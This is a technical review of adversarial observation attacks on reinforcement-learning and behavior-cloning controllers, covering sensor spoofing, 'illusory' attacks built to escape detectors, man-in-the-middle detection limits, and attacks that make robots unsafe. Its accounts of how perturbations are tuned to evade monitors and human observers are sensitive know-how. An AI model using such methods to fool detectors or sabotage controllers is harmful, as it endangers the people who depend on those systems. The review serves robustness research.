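The theorem allows the system to start in any state, but a drone's starting position is usually known. Suppose the drone with two position sensors and one speed sensor started at the 0-meter mark and has measured a speed of 10 meters per second for 10 seconds. It should be near the 100-meter mark. If the position sensors now report 100 and 160, and the attacker controls only one sensor, the 160 must be false, because if it were correct, both the other position reading and the speed readings would have to be false. Identifying the false reading requires the starting position and past speeds, so a policy with memory has an advantage over one that receives only the current readings.

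How much memory helps depends on how accurately the drone can predict its own motion. Suppose the speed sensor may have a constant error of up to 0.5 meters per second. If the false position jumps by 60 meters in one second, it implies an impossible speed, so the policy can reject it. But if the false position drifts by 0.3 meters per second, it will be 60 meters off after 200 seconds, and by then the position calculated from the speed readings could be off by 100 meters. The drift always stays within the speed sensor's possible error, so remembering more readings doesn't help the policy detect it. A speed sensor accurate to 0.1 meters per second would expose this drift, but the attacker could respond with a slower one.

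Fawzi and colleagues show that in a noiseless linear model with n state variables, using more than n successive sets of readings does not increase the number of attacked sensors the system can tolerate. For a state made up of position and speed, n is 2. With noise, a longer record still helps to average out random errors.

### Attacks that keep the readings consistent

Memory exposes a false reading only if it conflicts with something else the policy knows. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, designed attacks that avoid such conflicts. Their attacker tries to minimize the policy's return while keeping the sequence of observations and actions statistically close to normal. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

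KL(P₀‖P₁) = average under P₀ of ln(P₀/P₁) ≤ δ

where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of a given sequence without and with the attack. (The paper writes ε for δ, but ε is the perturbation budget here.)

A standard inequality converts δ into a limit on every possible detector. If a detector raises false alarms at rate α and detects attacks at rate d, then

α ln(α/d) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − d)) ≤ δ

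A detector with a 3% false-alarm rate can catch at most about 69% of attacks when δ is 1, 17% when it is 0.1, and 6% when it is 0.01. When δ is 0, it catches exactly 3% of attacks, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with δ = 0 a perfect illusory attack and illustrate it with a one-step task. The task starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and each state has its own correct action. The attacker always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The policy still receives A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, so the reports look normal, but its expected return falls from 1 to 1/6. Always reporting the wrong state would reduce the return to 0, but it would also reverse the frequencies and reveal the attack.

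These returns fit a reward of 2 for the correct action in A, 0.5 for the correct action in B, and 0 for a wrong action. We can use those rewards to calculate how other policies would perform.

| Policy | Return without attack | Return under the illusory attack |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the report | 1 | 1/6 |
| Act on the opposite of the report | 0 | 5/6 |
| Always choose the correct action for A | 2/3 | 2/3 |

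A policy that knew an attack was under way could recover most of the lost return by doing the opposite of what its sensor readings suggest. Without an attack, the same rule would earn nothing. The policy cannot infer from the readings alone whether it is under attack, just as it cannot infer a drone's position from spoofed readings.

In longer tasks, the attacker can simulate a false world. In CartPole, one of the test tasks, a policy moves a cart to balance a pole. The attacker reverses the signs of the first observation, so a pole leaning slightly right appears to lean slightly left. Both starts are equally likely, so the false reading doesn't look unusual. The attacker then calculates how the imaginary pole would respond to each of the policy's actions and reports the result, so the policy balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls.

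Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this attack and a learned illusory attack on CartPole and three other simulated tasks. They compared both attacks with a conventional one, trained with reinforcement learning to lower the return without regard to detection. The detector used a model of normal motion to check each observation against the previous one and the action taken. Its threshold gave about 3% false alarms. Each table cell shows the average return and then the share of episodes the detector flagged.

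| Task | No attack | Conventional attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.1%) | 9.3 (99.7%) | 9.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (97.7%) | −1,170 (4.9%) | −1,205 (3.6%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (97.1%) | −179 (4.7%) | 6 (3.3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3.4%) | −762 (95.6%) | −158 (3.5%) | 679 (3.2%) |

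The detector caught nearly all the conventional attacks and almost none of the illusory ones. Avoiding detection sometimes made the attack weaker. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop forward, the policy kept 71% of its return under the perfect illusory attack, but in CartPole the learned illusory attack did as much damage as the conventional one.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned the learned illusory attack to this detector's sensitivity, so a better detector might catch it. The perfect illusory attack should defeat any detector that relies on the same observations, but it had a larger perturbation budget and depends on a symmetry in the task's starting states.

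People did no better than the detector. Ten graduate students watched a video of normal behavior in Pendulum and CartPole, then judged whether each of a series of short clips showed the same system. They judged the system to be different in 34% of normal clips, 81% of clips of the conventional attack, and 32% of clips of the learned illusory attack. The rates for normal and illusory-attack clips were statistically indistinguishable. This is weak evidence about trained operators, because the group was small, the students had no experience with the systems, and the CartPole clips were only 10 frames long.

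The attacker in these experiments was also unusually powerful, able to falsify every observation, with knowledge of the policy's actions and an accurate model of the machine. A GPS spoofer usually has none of these advantages. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a weaker attacker in CartPole by protecting some of the observations. With true pole readings and false cart readings, an ordinary policy scored 9.8 out of 500, no better than without protection, while a policy trained alongside an attacker scored 182. When only the cart readings were true, the same training raised the score from 8.8 to just 15.5. Protecting a sensor therefore helps only if its readings carry information the task needs and the policy has learned to rely on them.

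### How well the attacker must know the machine

If an attacker's simulation of a system is imperfect, the false readings contain small errors that accumulate into evidence of an attack. *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* by Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020) calculates how quickly this happens in a linear system. The attacker is a "man in the middle" who intercepts both the commands to the machine and the readings that come back. The attacker first watches the system to estimate its dynamics, then takes control and sends simulated readings to the controller, which has the true model of those dynamics.

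For a system with a single state variable, let A be the true dynamics, Â the attacker's estimate, V the size of the simulated state, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The evidence that each reading provides, on average, is

C = (Â − A)² × V²/(2σ²)

To keep the rates of missed attacks and false alarms both near a small value η, any detector needs at least about ln(1/η)/C readings. Suppose Â is off by 0.1, V equals σ, and η is 0.01. Then C is 0.005, and the controller needs about 920 readings, or 92 seconds at ten readings a second. If the attacker's error is only 0.01, the controller needs a hundred times as many, which takes more than two and a half hours, and the attacker could do a great deal of damage in that time.

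The controller can speed up detection by using larger commands that make the simulated state larger. Doubling V cuts the detection time to a quarter, but it uses more energy and may disturb the task. If Â equals A, then C is zero and no controller can detect the attack, even one that knows the dynamics perfectly. But the attacker must first watch the system to gain this advantage. Rangi and colleagues show that, for a wide range of learning methods, the required watching time grows in proportion to the time the attacker wants to remain undetected.

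Many reinforcement learning agents have no explicit model of the machine's dynamics. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, designed a detector for such agents. It uses the agent's Q-function, which estimates the return from taking an action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. An accurate estimate should equal, on average, the next reward plus the discount factor γ times the value of the next state. The detector averages the difference between the estimate and this sum for each state-action pair, and raises an alarm if the largest average exceeds a threshold.

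Let E be an upper limit on the error in the agent's Q-function. Without an attack, every average eventually settles within (1 + γ)E of zero, so this is the threshold. Under attack, mistakes in the attacker's model shift the averages. Let Φ be the smallest such shift over all combinations of state and action. The detector is guaranteed to catch the attack without false alarms if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)E

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition. The agent must know the long-term value of its actions more accurately than the attacker can imitate it. If γ is 0.9 and the agent's estimates are within 0.5 of the truth, the threshold is 0.95, and the attacker's mistakes must shift every average by more than 1.9.

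An agent that has learned more is better protected here, but the relevant knowledge is not the same as capability. A policy that ranks actions correctly will choose the best one in every state even if its value estimates are far off, so it could earn a perfect return while its detector is useless. Protection also depends on how long the attacker has been learning. Rani and Franceschetti prove that, for any detector, the learning time the agent needs grows at least in proportion to the attacker's.

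The detector was tested in a simulated random walk with 11 positions, where the reward was highest in the center. Each combination of learning times was run for 1,000 trials. A roughly straight line separated the combinations in which the agent usually detected the attack from those in which it usually didn't, which matches the predicted proportional relationship.

The condition is necessary only for this detector's guarantee, and it is hard to meet. Because Φ is a minimum, the guarantee fails if the attacker's model is right about even one combination of state and action, although the detector may still catch mistakes elsewhere. Some mistakes also have no effect on value. In the random walk, positions equally far left and right of the center have the same value, so an attacker who confused left and right at the center would cause no shift there. An attacker who acts only 10% of the time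 also makes the shifts a tenth as large, so the agent's estimates must be ten times as accurate.

The discount factor, γ, may be the largest obstacle in practice. The learning time this detector needs grows in proportion to both the attacker's learning time and (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. The simulation used γ = 0.4, which makes that expression about 9. At γ = 0.99, a common choice for control tasks, it is about 4 million.

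## Deep reinforcement learning agents under observation attack

The limits above apply to any policy, however well trained, but agents trained only for reward usually fail long before they reach them. Their actions can change completely in response to errors so small that the false observation still contains all the information the task requires.

### Atari agents in 2017

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of observation attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return from each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) adjust the probability of each action during training, and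 the trained policy samples its actions from those probabilities.

All the agents had the same network structure. Each received the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 × 84 grayscale pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting parameters. They tested up to three that reached at least 80% of the best score and averaged the return over ten games.

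The attacker used the fast gradient sign method to change each pixel by at most ε, in the direction that made the agent's preferred action less likely. With ε = 0.001, the return often fell by half or more. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered frame as an image erases a change of 0.001. The result shows how sensitive the networks are, but an attacker could make this change only inside the agent's software, not through a camera.

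Huang and colleagues also tested an attack that limits the total change across all pixels, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a great deal. For the same ε, this attack did the most damage. In one Pong frame, it added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. Inserting a believable false object is closer to spoofing than adding faint noise is.

Agents from all three algorithms lost much of their return, but the DQN agents were the most susceptible, especially when every pixel was changed slightly in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The agents shared a network structure, so architecture does not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a DQN agent always takes its top-ranked action, so a slight change in the ranking can switch its action completely. The difference could also be due to chance, because some combinations of game and algorithm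 produced only one policy good enough to test.

The attacker doesn't need the agent's parameters. Huang and colleagues also calculated the changes using a different policy trained for the same game. These transferred attacks were less effective, particularly when the two policies were trained with different algorithms, but in most games they still reduced the return substantially at larger values of ε.

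### Random noise as a misleading test

How fragile an agent appears depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues trained agents to control three simulated walking robots, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and Humanoid, which has a full body and 376 readings. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor of TRPO, with settings that earlier researchers had tuned for performance. The undefended agents matched or exceeded published scores. The table gives the agents' average returns. Each row uses a single perturbation budget, applied to normalized readings.

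| Robot (budget) | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | Largest change of action | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 734 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid (0.075) | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 884 |

Random noise reduced the agents' return by at most 8%. The slight rise for Humanoid is well within the variation between episodes. As in the earlier steering example, random errors mostly cancel. They also differ from one step to the next, which gives the robot a chance to recover.

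The critic attack uses the value network from PPO training, which estimates how good a state is, to find a false state with a low estimate. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is the wrong quantity, because the damage depends on the effect of the agent's action in the true state. The next attack looks for the false state that changes the action most. It was very effective on Humanoid but not on Walker2d, where the largest change in action was evidently not the most harmful one.

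Zhang and colleagues designed a stronger attack called Robust Sarsa. The attacker runs the finished policy, records its rewards, and trains a new network to estimate the return from each action in each state. A penalty keeps the estimates from changing sharply when an action changes slightly. The attacker then searches for the false state that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest estimated return in the true state. This cut the Walker2d agent's return to 20% of its original value. An evaluator who had tried only the other three tests would have concluded that the agent kept about 97%. On Hopper and Humanoid, the lowest returns came from combining Robust Sarsa with the attack that changes the action most.

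Agents that play from images lost even more. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents on Atari games and attacked them by changing each pixel by at most ε = 1/255, one brightness step in an 8-bit image. They used projected gradient descent, which takes several small gradient steps instead of one and brings the result back within the permitted range after each. Ten steps reduced the average score in Pong from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. The score fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

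### Benchmarks from 2026

Recent benchmarks still find large losses, with wide differences between tasks. For *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) trained six agents with a popular open-source library and its default settings. Three of them land a simulated spacecraft (LunarLander) using eight readings, and three drive on a simulated highway using 25. They attacked each agent with budgets from 0 to 0.05, averaged its return over that range, and divided the average by its return without an attack. A score of 1 means no loss on average. Because the average includes weak attacks, an agent could score 0.75 if its return was unaffected up to a budget of 0.025 and then fell steadily to zero at 0.05.

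The table shows the undefended LunarLander agents. SAC is soft actor-critic, another common algorithm.

| Agent | Best return in training | One gradient step | Ten gradient steps | Only the two most influential readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 286.0 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| DQN | 273.4 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| PPO | 122.5 | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |

The agent with the highest return in training had the lowest score under attack, but it withstood the single-step attack better than the DQN agent did. The comparison is also uneven because ε was defined differently across agents. For DQN and PPO, which choose among a few fixed engine commands, ε limited the change in each reading. For SAC, which sets the engine power continuously, ε limited the combined size of all the changes, √(Σδᵢ²), which is a stricter limit at the same ε.

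Mohan and colleagues attribute PPO's scores above 1 to a weak policy that small disturbances occasionally improved. Its return collapsed at larger budgets, so these scores are not a sign of robustness. On the highway, every undefended score lay between 0.97 and 1.00. The PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under all three attacks, possibly because it took the same actions whatever it observed, like the "always move" policy in the three-state example.

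*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan et al., 2026) tested four agents from the Dreamer family, which are built around a world model, a network that learns to predict how a situation will develop. Each agent condenses a camera image into a short list of numbers and combines it with a memory of earlier images. At every step it predicts its next internal state and corrects the prediction with the new image, much as a Kalman filter does. A false image can therefore corrupt the memory and affect later actions.

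Across 20 simulated control tasks, attacks on the value estimates, the memory or the predictions could do as much damage as attacks directly on the actions. Perturbations early in an episode, or on many frames, were especially harmful. The benchmark's main robustness score divides by a fixed constant rather than by each agent's return without an attack, so it also depends on how well the agent performs when it isn't attacked. On one set of tasks, the best and worst of the four agents had returns of 943 and 859 without an attack. If each kept half its return on average under attack, their robustness scores would be 0.47 and 0.43, although both had lost the same share.

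### Safety violations that barely affect the return

All these results concern return, but an attack can make an agent dangerous without lowering its return much. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on controllers trained to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost within a limit. The attacker could not read a controller's parameters or send it trial inputs, but had 20 recorded episodes of safe behavior and a simulator of the same task.

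The attack uses three networks. A motion model, trained on the recordings, predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. A substitute policy, trained in the simulator, stands in for the unknown controller. A scoring network learns to distinguish situations in the safe recordings from those the substitute policy gets into during training, so a high score marks a situation that safe controllers tend to avoid. At each step, the attacker alters the current observation slightly, calculates how the substitute policy would respond, predicts the next observation and scores it. The attacker makes 25 such adjustments to raise the score, then passes the altered observation to the real controller.

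In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the safety cost counts the steps at which the car exceeds 10 km/h. Leaving the road or colliding ends the episode but adds no cost. At the largest budget, the attack raised the average cost from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only 4%, from 256.5 to 246.7. Twelve speeding steps is few for an episode that can last 1,001 steps. Fan and colleagues found far more violations in four other simulated tasks, which last at most 300 steps.

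| Task | Unsafe steps per episode without attack | Unsafe steps at the largest budget shown |
|---|---|---|
| Car driving in a circle | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| Car driving along a corridor | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| Drone flying in a circle | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| Drone flying along a corridor | 0.00 | 256.14 |

The return reflects a safety violation only if the violation also reduces the reward, and in the running task described earlier, speeding would increase the reward. For the drone in the corridor, where the cost covers both speeding and leaving the corridor, the number of unsafe steps rose from 9 to 256 as the attack budget increased, but the return also rose, from 829 to 964. The return without an attack was 1,137, so a comparison of returns alone would have ranked the attack with the most unsafe steps as the least harmful.

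The total cost per episode can also be misleading. As the attack budget for the drone flying in a circle increased from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of unsafe steps rose from 9% to 26%. But the total cost fell once the budget exceeded 0.05, because more episodes ended early (94% at the largest budget, compared with 4% at the smallest). Evaluators therefore need the cost per step and the rate of early endings as well as the totals.

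Random noise also looks more harmful when researchers measure safety. At ε = 0.10, uniform noise raised the number of unsafe steps from 0 to 129 for the drone in the corridor, and from less than 1 to 39 for the car driving in a circle. The computed attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget.

Fan and colleagues also tested the attack on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. A separate network condensed each camera image into 128 numbers, and the controller combined these with the measured speed and turning rate. At ε = 0.1, the attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, and the median run lasted 93 of 300 steps. With random noise of the same size, the robot stayed on the track in all 5 runs, as it did in all 20 comparison runs without an attack. Five noise runs is a small sample, but if noise and attack were equally dangerous,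 the chance that all five would be among the seven runs that stayed on the track would be about 1 in 2,000.

The choice of target mattered here as well. When the attacker used the same substitute policy but tried only to change that policy's action as much as possible, the robot left the track in 10 of 25 runs. In every case the attacker changed the controller's 130 inputs, not the scene in front of the camera. Changing those inputs requires access to the robot's perception software, so the result doesn't show that someone could do the same by projecting light at the lens.

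### Network size and training algorithm

A good score evidently does not prevent large losses, but better agents might lose less than worse ones. The available comparisons vary four things: network size, the training algorithm, the presence of a world model, and the score itself. Only the score counts as capability here. A larger network or a world model may raise the score, but an agent can have either and still perform badly.

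*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measures what share of an agent's possible inputs leads to an unsafe action. In its grid task, the agent moves between obstacles toward a goal. The agent receives the goal's position, its own position with an error of up to half a cell, and four readings that show whether each neighboring cell is blocked. The safety rule forbids moving into a cell that the sensors report as blocked. In a second task, a simulated wheeled robot navigates with a laser scanner.

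Verification software checks such a rule for whole ranges of inputs at once. It calculates the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer, up to the outputs. If every output in the resulting range satisfies the rule, those inputs are safe, and if every output violates it, they are unsafe. Otherwise the software splits the inputs into smaller ranges and repeats the calculation. The adversarial rate is the unsafe share of the input space.

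Ordinary testing can miss unsafe inputs. Corsi and colleagues ran 25 grid agents for 500 episodes each without a single collision, but the software found unsafe inputs for all five of the training runs that produced those agents. Five agents for the wheeled robot collided in 1–2% of ordinary episodes, but in 17–23% of episodes that started close to an unsafe input.

The adversarial rate increased with network size in both tasks:

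| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Grid task | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 0.09% | 1.69% |
| 4 × 128 | 0.12% | 2.14% |
| 4 × 256 | 0.17% | 2.52% |
| 6 × 256 | 0.20% | 4.59% |

Corsi and colleagues included only networks that passed a performance threshold, so they compared networks of different sizes with roughly the same score. If the correlation is real, it means that larger networks tend to have more unsafe inputs than smaller ones that perform about as well, not that better agents are more fragile.

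The evidence for the correlation is also limited. Each figure is an average over the four best networks of that size. Depth and width changed together, and the results for the three smaller sizes overlap widely in the navigation task. Five navigation agents that differed only in their random starting parameters had rates from 0.8% to 2.8%, a larger relative difference than that between the smallest and largest networks in the table. The rate counts all inputs equally, including those the robot would never receive, and it does not measure the return under attack.

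Corsi and colleagues found that unsafe inputs were specific to each agent. When other navigation agents started near the first agent's unsafe inputs, their collision rate did not rise. This seems to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues, whose attacks transferred between policies. One difference is that a transferred attack recalculates the change to the observations as the episode proceeds, whereas Corsi and colleagues only reused starting situations.

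The training algorithm has no consistent effect across these studies. DQN agents were the most fragile in the 2017 Atari tests, but in LunarLander the SAC agent did worse than the DQN agent under two attacks and better under the third. Corsi and colleagues also trained four navigation agents with TD3, which, like DQN, learns from estimates of the return. These agents succeeded about as often as the PPO agents, and their adversarial rates ranged from 1.0% to 6.5%.

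### World models

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) found that DreamerV3, an agent with a world model, generally did better than TD3, PPO and a version of PPO with memory when the camera failed. Each agent had to drive a simulated robot to a goal in a 10 × 10 meter maze. During the tests, the camera image turned black whenever the robot entered a randomly located rectangle, a failure the agents had never encountered in training.

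Without blackouts, DreamerV3 reached the goal in 90.8% of episodes, TD3 in 88.8%, PPO with memory in 82.2% and ordinary PPO in 71.6%. The order stayed the same with a blackout area of 3 × 3 meters, where DreamerV3 succeeded in 73.2% of episodes and TD3 in 68.4%. With areas of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 meters, all four agents' success rates fell sharply.

DreamerV3's lead in the maze may have come from driving better wherever the camera worked. Its world model could in principle let it continue from its own predictions when the images stop, but a simpler test casts doubt on this explanation. Wisniewski and colleagues removed the obstacles and put the blackout area around the goal, so that the robot had to cross it. All four agents reached the goal in nearly every run with a working camera, but hardly ever with even the smallest blackout area. PPO's successes fell from 100 in 100 runs to 5, because the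 robot stopped when the image turned black.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the world model, because DreamerV3 used a different learning algorithm, a different network and smaller images than the other agents. Memory alone does not explain its lead, since PPO with memory did worse than TD3, which has none. A black image is much easier to handle than a spoofed one because the failure is obvious. The Dreamer agents in ARB4WM received plausible images with small errors, but their world models did not prevent serious losses.

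### Higher and lower scores under the same disturbance

The most direct way to test whether capability affects robustness is to compare a better agent with a worse one on the same task under the same disturbance. Zhang et al. and Wisniewski et al. tested several such pairs. The table gives each agent's result without and with the disturbance, then the share it retained. TD3 was developed from DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient).

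| Task and disturbance | Higher-scoring agent | Lower-scoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, strongest attack, ε = 0.075 | DDPG: 3,302 → 606 (0.18) | PPO: 3,168 → 734 (0.23) |
| Walker2d, strongest attack, ε = 0.05 | PPO: 4,620 → 914 (0.20) | DDPG: 1,870 → 790 (0.42) |
| Maze, camera blackout, 3 × 3 m | DreamerV3: 90.8% → 73.2% (0.81) | TD3: 88.8% → 68.4% (0.77) |
| Maze, random laser-scanner noise, 7 × 7 m | TD3: 87.2% → 51.4% (0.59) | PPO: 83.0% → 35.2% (0.42) |

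The better agent kept a larger share of its performance when the camera failed or the scanner was noisy, but a smaller share under a computed attack. This would make sense if the skills that raise an agent's score also help it cope with ordinary faults, but not with errors chosen to exploit its network. Four pairs of agents are too few to establish this, and the agents in each pair differ in training algorithm as well as score. The two Hopper scores are also nearly equal, and the DDPG agent's return on Walker2d varied greatly between episodes. On Walker2d, the better agent still earned more under attack, despite losing a larger share.

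Fan and colleagues found that controllers with lower returns could be safer under attack. They attacked several controllers for the car in the corridor, trained with a different safe-learning algorithm. These drove more slowly and earned returns of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the original controller. They had no unsafe steps at attack budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20, they had 29 to 68 unsafe steps per episode, compared with 257 for the original. The original controller was more capable, as measured by return, but it probably had less room for error because it drove closer to the speed limit.

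### Superhuman Go programs

Even superhuman programs can have severe weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The opponents won more than 97% of their games by steering KataGo into positions that it badly misjudged, rather than by playing well in general. They changed the real state of the game through legal moves, and KataGo always received the true position of every stone, so this is not a spoofing result. It is related to spoofing because both attacks exploit situations that matter little to a program's ordinary score, so training for that score may never correct the program's errors there.

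## Imitation-learned robot policies under observation attack

Behavior cloning trains a policy only to reproduce the demonstrator's recorded actions, without measuring whether the task succeeds, and the recordings seldom contain false sensor readings. A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, receives a lower return in training when it fails, whatever the cause.

### What the cloning loss leaves open

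Behavior cloning chooses the network's parameters to minimize

loss = average over all recorded pairs (x, a) of ℓ(π(x), a)

where x is an observation, a is the demonstrator's action, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between that action and the policy's, often the squared distance. The policy's response to a false observation x′ affects the loss only if something similar to x′ appears in the recordings.

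Suppose two cameras each estimate a cup's position along a table. In the demonstrations, the two estimates always agree, and the demonstrator always reaches for that position. A policy that reaches for w₁ × (first estimate) + w₂ × (second estimate) reproduces the demonstrations perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, as with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 or 10 and −9. If an attacker can shift each estimate by 1 centimeter in either direction, the hand can be off by at most 1 centimeter with the first pair of weights, but by as much as 19 centimeters with the second.

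Noise in the recordings would lead training to favor the even weights. If each estimate had an independent error of about 1 millimeter, the extreme weights would typically miss by 13 millimeters and the even weights by less than 1, so the even weights would have a lower loss. As in reinforcement learning, however, training favors weights that tolerate only the kinds of error that occur during training. A camera image contains thousands of pixel values, and recordings of a single task vary them in only a few of the possible ways.

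Recorded demonstrations seldom show how to recover from a mistake, because skilled demonstrators rarely make one. If a false image makes the arm reach past a cup, the next image may be accurate but unlike anything in the recordings. A reinforcement learning agent makes such mistakes during training and can learn to correct them.

### One fixed pattern against five cloning methods

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked policies from five behavior cloning methods.

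| Method | How it produces an action | What training minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behavior cloning | Calculates the action directly from the observation | Squared distance from the demonstrator's action |
| LSTM-GMM | Uses a memory of earlier observations to calculate probabilities for different actions | Improbability of the demonstrator's action |
| Implicit behavior cloning (IBC) | Scores many candidate actions and searches for the best | Errors in ranking the demonstrator's action above random alternatives |
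| Diffusion Policy | Starts with random numbers and removes noise in steps until a sequence of actions remains | Error in predicting noise added to the demonstrator's actions |
| VQ-BET | Predicts codes that stand for short action sequences, then adds a correction | Errors in the codes and the correction |

The attacker computes a single pattern in advance and adds it to every camera image while the robot works, much as a constant GPS offset adds the same error to every reading. The pattern starts blank. In each pass through the demonstrations, the attacker adds the current pattern to the images, calculates how each of the pattern's pixels affects the policy's training loss, and adjusts each one slightly to raise the loss. The budget ε, which limits the change to each pixel, is 0.0625, or 16 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

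The policies controlled a simulated robot arm with a front camera and a wrist camera. In Lift, the arm had to raise a cube; in Can, move a soda can into a small bin; and in Square, fit a square nut over a rod. The attacker altered the images from both cameras but not the arm's readings of its own position. Kalra and colleagues ran each combination 150 times, with 50 starting arrangements for each of three random seeds. The table shows success rates without and with the attack.

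| Method | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behavior cloning | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| IBC | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.01 |
| VQ-BET | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.02 |

Four of the methods succeeded in at least 95% of Lift runs without an attack, but their success rates under attack ranged from 0% to 47%. IBC had the lowest success rate in Lift without an attack and the highest under attack, and its 7-point drop could be due to chance. Its results in Can and Square are not evidence of robustness, because it almost never completed those tasks even without an attack. Diffusion Policy was by far the most capable method in Square without an attack, but it lost nearly all its successes under attack.

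Under attack, the Lift scores of Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET varied widely between the three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.35. With 50 runs per seed, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07, so something else must have differed between the seeds, perhaps the pattern or the policy's parameters. The average scores are too uncertain to show which of the two methods is more robust, but both probably withstood the attack better than vanilla behavior cloning and LSTM-GMM.

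Kalra and colleagues suggest that IBC benefits from the random sampling in its search for an action, whereas a fixed pattern pushes all of Diffusion Policy's denoising steps the same way. Alternatively, the attack on IBC may have been weaker. The attacker always aimed to raise the training loss. For vanilla behavior cloning, that loss is the error in the action, but for IBC it is an error in ranking, which may have less influence on the action the search selects. Similarly, the undefended Walker2d agent seemed robust until Zhang and colleagues changed which quantity the attack targeted.

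Memory did not protect LSTM-GMM, which failed every attacked run in Lift and Square. The pattern was identical in every frame, so comparing successive images would not have exposed it. The unaltered readings of the arm's position might have exposed it, because they could conflict with where the arm appeared in the image. But the demonstrations contained no such conflicts for the policy to learn from, and the arm's position doesn't reveal where the cube or nut is.

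### Patterns computed on another policy

Kalra and colleagues also tested attackers who did not have the target policy's parameters. Some computed the pattern on a policy trained with a different method, and others on a separate policy trained with the same method. The table shows the resulting success rates, and its "other methods" column averages them over patterns from the four other methods.

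| Task and target | No attack | Random pattern | Other methods | Same method, other parameters | Target's own parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, vanilla behavior cloning | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Can, LSTM-GMM | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Can, Diffusion Policy | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Can, VQ-BET | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Square, vanilla behavior cloning | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
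| Square, LSTM-GMM | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Square, Diffusion Policy | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Square, VQ-BET | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The more capable policies had an advantage against patterns from other methods. In Square, Diffusion Policy succeeded at least 87% of the time against each of them. VQ-BET was the most resistant target in Can, but in Square it did no better than vanilla behavior cloning.

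The comparison slightly favors Diffusion Policy because its average excludes the patterns computed on Diffusion Policy, which were the most damaging. Those patterns reduced vanilla behavior cloning to 0.01 in Can and 0.04 in Square, slightly lower than patterns from another vanilla policy did. A capable policy may therefore be a good substitute for an attacker to train, even if the target uses a different method.

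Diffusion Policy's advantage nearly disappeared when the attacker used another Diffusion Policy, which reduced its success rate to 0.00 in Can and 0.12 in Square. In Lift, however, patterns from the same method left Diffusion Policy at 0.97 and VQ-BET at 1.00, so most of the white-box damage in that task depended on the target's exact parameters.

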